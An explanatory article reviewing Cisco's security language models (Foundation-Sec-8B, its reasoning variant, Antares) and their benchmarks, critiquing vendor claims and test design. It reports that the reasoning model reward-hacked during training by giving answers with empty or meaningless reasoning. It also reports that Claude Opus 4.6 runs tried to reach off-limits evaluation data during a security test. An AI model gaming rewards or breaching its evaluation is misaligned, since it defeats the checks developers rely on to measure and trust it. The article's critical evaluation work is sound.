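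The whole process discarded about 90% of the files and left just under 25 gibibytes (GiB) of clean text, about 0.6% of the original volume. Part of that reduction came from stripping formatting code from web pages. The team also removed repeated paragraphs and personal information, and gave extra weight to good material on attackers' methods.

The resulting dataset contained 5.1 billion tokens, compared with fewer than 2 billion for typical earlier security models. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 8 billion for the same base model and doesn't explain the difference. The lower figure is probably more reliable because it comes from the report that documents the data.

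### Foundation-Sec-8B against the larger Llama

The model improved most at matching vulnerabilities to their root causes. In this test, a model reads the public record of a flaw (a CVE) and picks the type of weakness behind it from a standard catalog (the CWE list). For example, if a program passes a user's text straight into a system command, the right answer is CWE-78, command injection.

Kassianik and colleagues ran each test ten times and reported the average share of correct answers:

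| Test | Llama 3.1-8B | Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench: root causes | 0.630 | 0.720 | 0.709 |
| CTIBench: multiple choice on threat intelligence | 0.623 | 0.662 | 0.678 |
| CyberMetric: security standards and publications | 0.848 | 0.848 | 0.918 |
| SecBench: broad security knowledge | 0.735 | 0.723 | 0.832 |

On root causes, the score rose by 9 percentage points, from 0.630 to 0.720, so the model got about 90 more of the test's 1,000 records right. The team reports this as a 14.29% improvement, which is relative to the starting score.

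At the launch, Cisco claimed that Foundation-Sec-8B "matches or outperforms" the 70-billion-parameter Llama. It is fair to say that it matches Llama on the two CTIBench tests. The claim that it outperforms Llama depends on a lead of about 11 records in 1,000 on the root-cause test, which is smaller than the typical variation between Foundation-Sec-8B's own runs. Llama leads by 7 points on CyberMetric and 11 on SecBench. The figures support the technical report's narrower claim that Foundation-Sec-8B matches Llama on certain tasks.

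The extra training did not raise Llama 3.1-8B's scores on CyberMetric or SecBench. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, from 61.7% to 59.3%. Small losses like this are common when developers train a model further on one subject.

The large gain on root causes may partly reflect memorization. The team wanted CVE pages in its training text, and public CVE records often include the CWE category, so the training data may have contained some of the answers. The team later tested its reasoning model on newer records, which helps address this concern.

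### The instruction-following model

The April 2025 base model could not reliably hold a conversation. In August 2025 the team released a version that could, which Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) describe in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*. The team trained it on example conversations, then on data about which answers people prefer. The team avoided teaching the model new security facts at this stage because earlier research suggested that doing so makes a model more likely to invent facts.

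The new version kept most of the base model's advantage on root causes. In the team's later tests, it scored 70.4%, compared with 53.1% for Meta's instruction-following Llama of the same size.

Its advantage in following instructions is less certain. Weerawardhena and colleagues reported a 2-point lead over Meta's model on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about things such as format. The two models tied when Yang and colleagues tested them with different software. The lead on AlpacaEval 2, which estimates which answers people would prefer, shrank from 11 points to about 8.

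In the August report, the team also checked for leaked test questions and found that Primus-Reasoning, a public training dataset, contained most of CTIBench's root-cause test. Training on it would inflate a model's scores. But the team checked only datasets for the later stages of training, so the results don't show whether the web text used to train the base model contained answers.

### The reasoning model

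The reasoning model's card, Cisco's *Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning* (2026), lists a release date of January 28, 2026. Nine months earlier, some reporters had described the model as already released.

Yang and colleagues first trained the model on about two million examples with written reasoning, which they generated using Gemini 2.5 Flash. More than a quarter of the examples were about security, and about a third were mathematics and coding problems. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote five answers to each question, a program checked which were correct, and the training made correct answers more likely.

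This led to a failure known as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. The program checked only the final answer, and the training method favored short outputs. The model learned to give correct answers with empty or meaningless reasoning, sometimes just the word "No". The team added a penalty for reasoning that was missing, very short or repetitive. The team promotes the reasoning as something analysts can audit, but the penalty only makes the model write something substantial. It can't guarantee that the written steps are how the model reached its answer.

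The model scored 75.3% on root causes, the highest in the comparison, ahead of GPT-5 at 72.8%. The team also built a similar test from 3,000 records dated 2024 and 2025, on which its model scored 70.4% and GPT-5 scored 70.1%, effectively a tie. Scores for GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B fell about as much on the newer records as the Cisco model's did, so memorized answers probably don't explain most of its strength. The check isn't perfect, because the model's training data runs to April 2025 and could include some of the newer records.

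The reasoning model did much worse on the team's own 200-question test of multi-step security reasoning. The team reported a score of 41.1%, compared with 50.7% for Llama 3.3-70B and 64.3% for GPT-5.

The most informative comparison may be with Qwen-3-8B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba of about the same size. Each model scored higher on five of the ten security tests. Qwen was well ahead on CyberMetric and SecBench, while Cisco's model was well ahead on identifying root causes and attack techniques. A security team has a good reason to choose Cisco's model for either of those tasks, but not if it wants a small model with broad security knowledge.

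At the launch, Cisco also claimed that its 8-billion-parameter model beat models "three orders of magnitude larger", which would have about 8 trillion parameters. Yang and colleagues emphasize comparisons with Llama 3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B, which are 9 and 15 times larger. GPT-5 may be larger still, but OpenAI has not published its size and released the model after Cisco made the claim. Beating a model 15 times larger on root causes is a good result, but that is far less than the thousandfold difference Cisco claimed.

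### How Antares searches a codebase

The Foundation-Sec models answer questions about security, while Antares searches a codebase through a read-only terminal. Given a type of weakness, such as command injection, it might search for a risky function, open a promising file from the results and then search for whatever calls that file. After at most 15 commands, it must either submit a list of suspicious files or report that it found none. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco’s open-weight Antares models make vulnerability localization cheaper* (2026), Antares also provides a record of its commands, so a reviewer can see how it reached its list.

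The Granite models behind Antares scored almost zero on this task before further training. The team first trained them on security reasoning and examples of terminal searches. It then used reinforcement learning on codebases with known flaws, rewarding the models mainly for naming the right files. The smaller models learned to search widely and submit more files, while Antares-3B spent more of its commands reading files and submitted fewer.

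Cisco created the Vulnerability Localization Benchmark to measure this skill. It has 500 tasks from 290 real codebases. The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of submitted files that are vulnerable) with recall (the share of vulnerable files that the model submitted). In one task with two vulnerable files, Antares found both, while GPT-5.5 submitted one of them and one wrong file, for a score of 0.5.

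These are some of the average scores that Vijay and colleagues report:

| Model or tool | Parameters | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | not public | 0.229 |
| Antares-3B | 3 billion | 0.223 |
| Antares-1B | 1 billion | 0.209 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 0.186 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not public | 0.152 |
| Antares-350M | 350 million | 0.135 |
| Semgrep, a rule-based code scanner | not applicable | 0.086 |

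Antares-1B is impressive for its size, but all the scores are low. On average, it found only 22% of the vulnerable files in a task. It did far better on codebases under 100 kilobytes, with an F1 of 0.843, but only 20 of the 500 tasks involved codebases that small. Almost half involved codebases over 10 megabytes, where GPT-5.5 did better than Antares.

Performance also depends on the type of flaw. According to fdtn-ai's *antares-350m* model card, the smallest model works best on flaws with distinctive patterns that a text search can find. It does poorly on memory leaks, incorrect permissions and other flaws that can't be found without understanding what the code does.

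The benchmark has a second part, in which the model is given code that has already been fixed and should report that it found nothing. Vijay and colleagues did not run it. This is a serious gap, because every task they did run contained a vulnerability, and Antares-1B submitted files in more than 99% of them. In practice, most searches for a particular weakness should find nothing, so a model that nearly always names a file could create a lot of work for whoever checks its results.

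### What the cost comparison includes

Antares-3B completed all 500 tasks in about 15 minutes on one Nvidia H100 chip, at an estimated cost of less than $1. GPT-5.5 took about five hours and cost $141. The Antares estimate is consistent with the chip rental price the team used, $2 to $4 an hour.

The comparison is between the price of renting a chip for exactly as long as the work takes and OpenAI's retail price. A company whose chip is often idle would save less. GPT-5.5 cost about 28 cents per task, which is trivial for an occasional investigation, so the saving matters most to a company that wants to check every code change for many types of weakness. Cisco has kept Antares-3B private, but the smaller models should be at least as cheap to run, and Antares-350M finished in about 11 minutes.

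Results improved with a larger budget. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.284 when the team gave it its usual coding software and no limit on commands, in a run that cost about $1,658. The run took place in May 2026, before the release of the stronger models that the team has since tested on Sec-ACE.

### Sec-ACE

Sec-ACE is the team's broadest benchmark, with 1,294 challenges for AI agents. Antipov (2026) breaks them down in *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab. The largest group is 850 capture-the-flag (CTF) problems from security competitions, in which the agent must find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". In another 229, the agent attacks a running system with known weaknesses, including the Apache Struts flaw behind the 2017 Equifax breach.

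The defensive part has 37 simulated incidents with 325 questions, in which agents study system logs or phishing campaigns to work out what an attacker did. In the remaining 178 challenges, agents repair real vulnerabilities in published software.

The testing software compares flags and defensive answers with the correct ones, and checks whether an attack achieved its goal. Repairs are harder to grade because there can be many ways to fix a flaw. Yang and Karbasi use a language model to judge whether each repair fixes the problem. They also report whether the repaired code still falls to a known attack and whether it passes the project's own tests. Those results are stronger evidence than the language model's judgment, but Antipov notes that they are not available for every challenge.

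By November 10, 2026, Yang and Karbasi had results for 28 models, and none led in every area. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber solved 78.9% of the CTF problems, the highest score, and succeeded in 86.9% of the attacks on running systems. Claude Opus 5.5 led on defense with 76.6%, and Claude Fable 5.1 led on repairs with 74.7%. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model at about 6 cents per CTF problem, beat the three most expensive.

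The offensive rankings leave out some of the strongest models. Ten of the 28 have no offensive results, in eight cases because their providers refused the tasks or don't offer them. Those ten hold seven of the eight best defensive scores, probably because companies put the tightest limits on their most capable models. Of the models tested on offense, GPT-6 Cyber scored highest, but a restricted model might have beaten it.

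Antipov's account of the results names no Cisco model, but it covers only the leaders, not the full leaderboard. The team's models would be poor candidates anyway. Antares produces a list of files, so it can't capture a flag or repair a program. Sec-ACE depends on the ability to use software tools over several steps, and Foundation-Sec-8B scored zero when Vijay and colleagues tested that ability.

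### Can outsiders trust Cisco's tests?

A developer that writes the test for its own model chooses the task, the rules and the competitors, and even honest choices can change the result greatly. In 2025, Cisco tested how well DeepHat, a rival security model, rated the severity of flaws, and it scored 0.808. In the 2026 report, it scored 0.045. The team attributes the drop to a new requirement that answers appear on the last line, because DeepHat often put them elsewhere.

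The software around a model can matter just as much. Vijay and colleagues cite outside results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 80% at finding the files to change in one setup, but less than 1% in a different setup on a related test. On Cisco's vulnerability benchmark, GPT-5 scored 0.048, half the score of the smaller GPT-5 Mini. The larger model's lower score suggests that the benchmark partly measures how well a model works under Cisco's rules.

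*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes another problem with security tests. They measure how well an agent finds and exploits weaknesses in a system, so a capable agent may also be good at breaking into the test itself. In the team's own trial of Claude Opus 4.6, twelve runs tried to reach off-limits information about the evaluation. The team discarded and repeated those runs.

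The choice of topics limits what a buyer can learn from the scores. Weerawardhena and colleagues found that common security benchmarks contain far too much application security and too little security operations. Sorting alerts is one of the main uses Cisco recommends for the Foundation-Sec models, but their scores mostly measure how well they answer knowledge questions and classify vulnerabilities. Sec-ACE's simulated incidents are much closer to the work of a security operations center.

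Some of the evidence depends less on Cisco's choices. The team tested Antares-3B on SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark of ordinary software problems, without training it for that task. The model scored 66.5% at finding the files that needed changes, close to the 68.5% of a 4-billion-parameter model built for that task. Cisco tested its reasoning model on CyberMetric and SecEval, which are also standard outside the company. *RedSage* (2026) and *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), which present other groups' security models, both use them.

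There is little independent evidence of how well Antares performs. Reza Shokri, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, praised Antares-1B's ability to recognize several kinds of vulnerability, but his comments appeared in Cisco's launch announcement and included no scores. An outside developer, emiluzelac, adapted the model to search WordPress plugins and called the result *WardenSight-1B*. No outside group appears to have published its own run of the 500-task benchmark.

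Cisco has less of a conflict of interest with Sec-ACE, since it doesn't sell a rival to the leading models. In the announcement, Stanford professor Ashish Goel argued that benchmarks should be independent of model developers and that Cisco was well placed to maintain one. Cisco also develops models, though, and it works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models took the top scores. But it has published the test code, so others can check the results.
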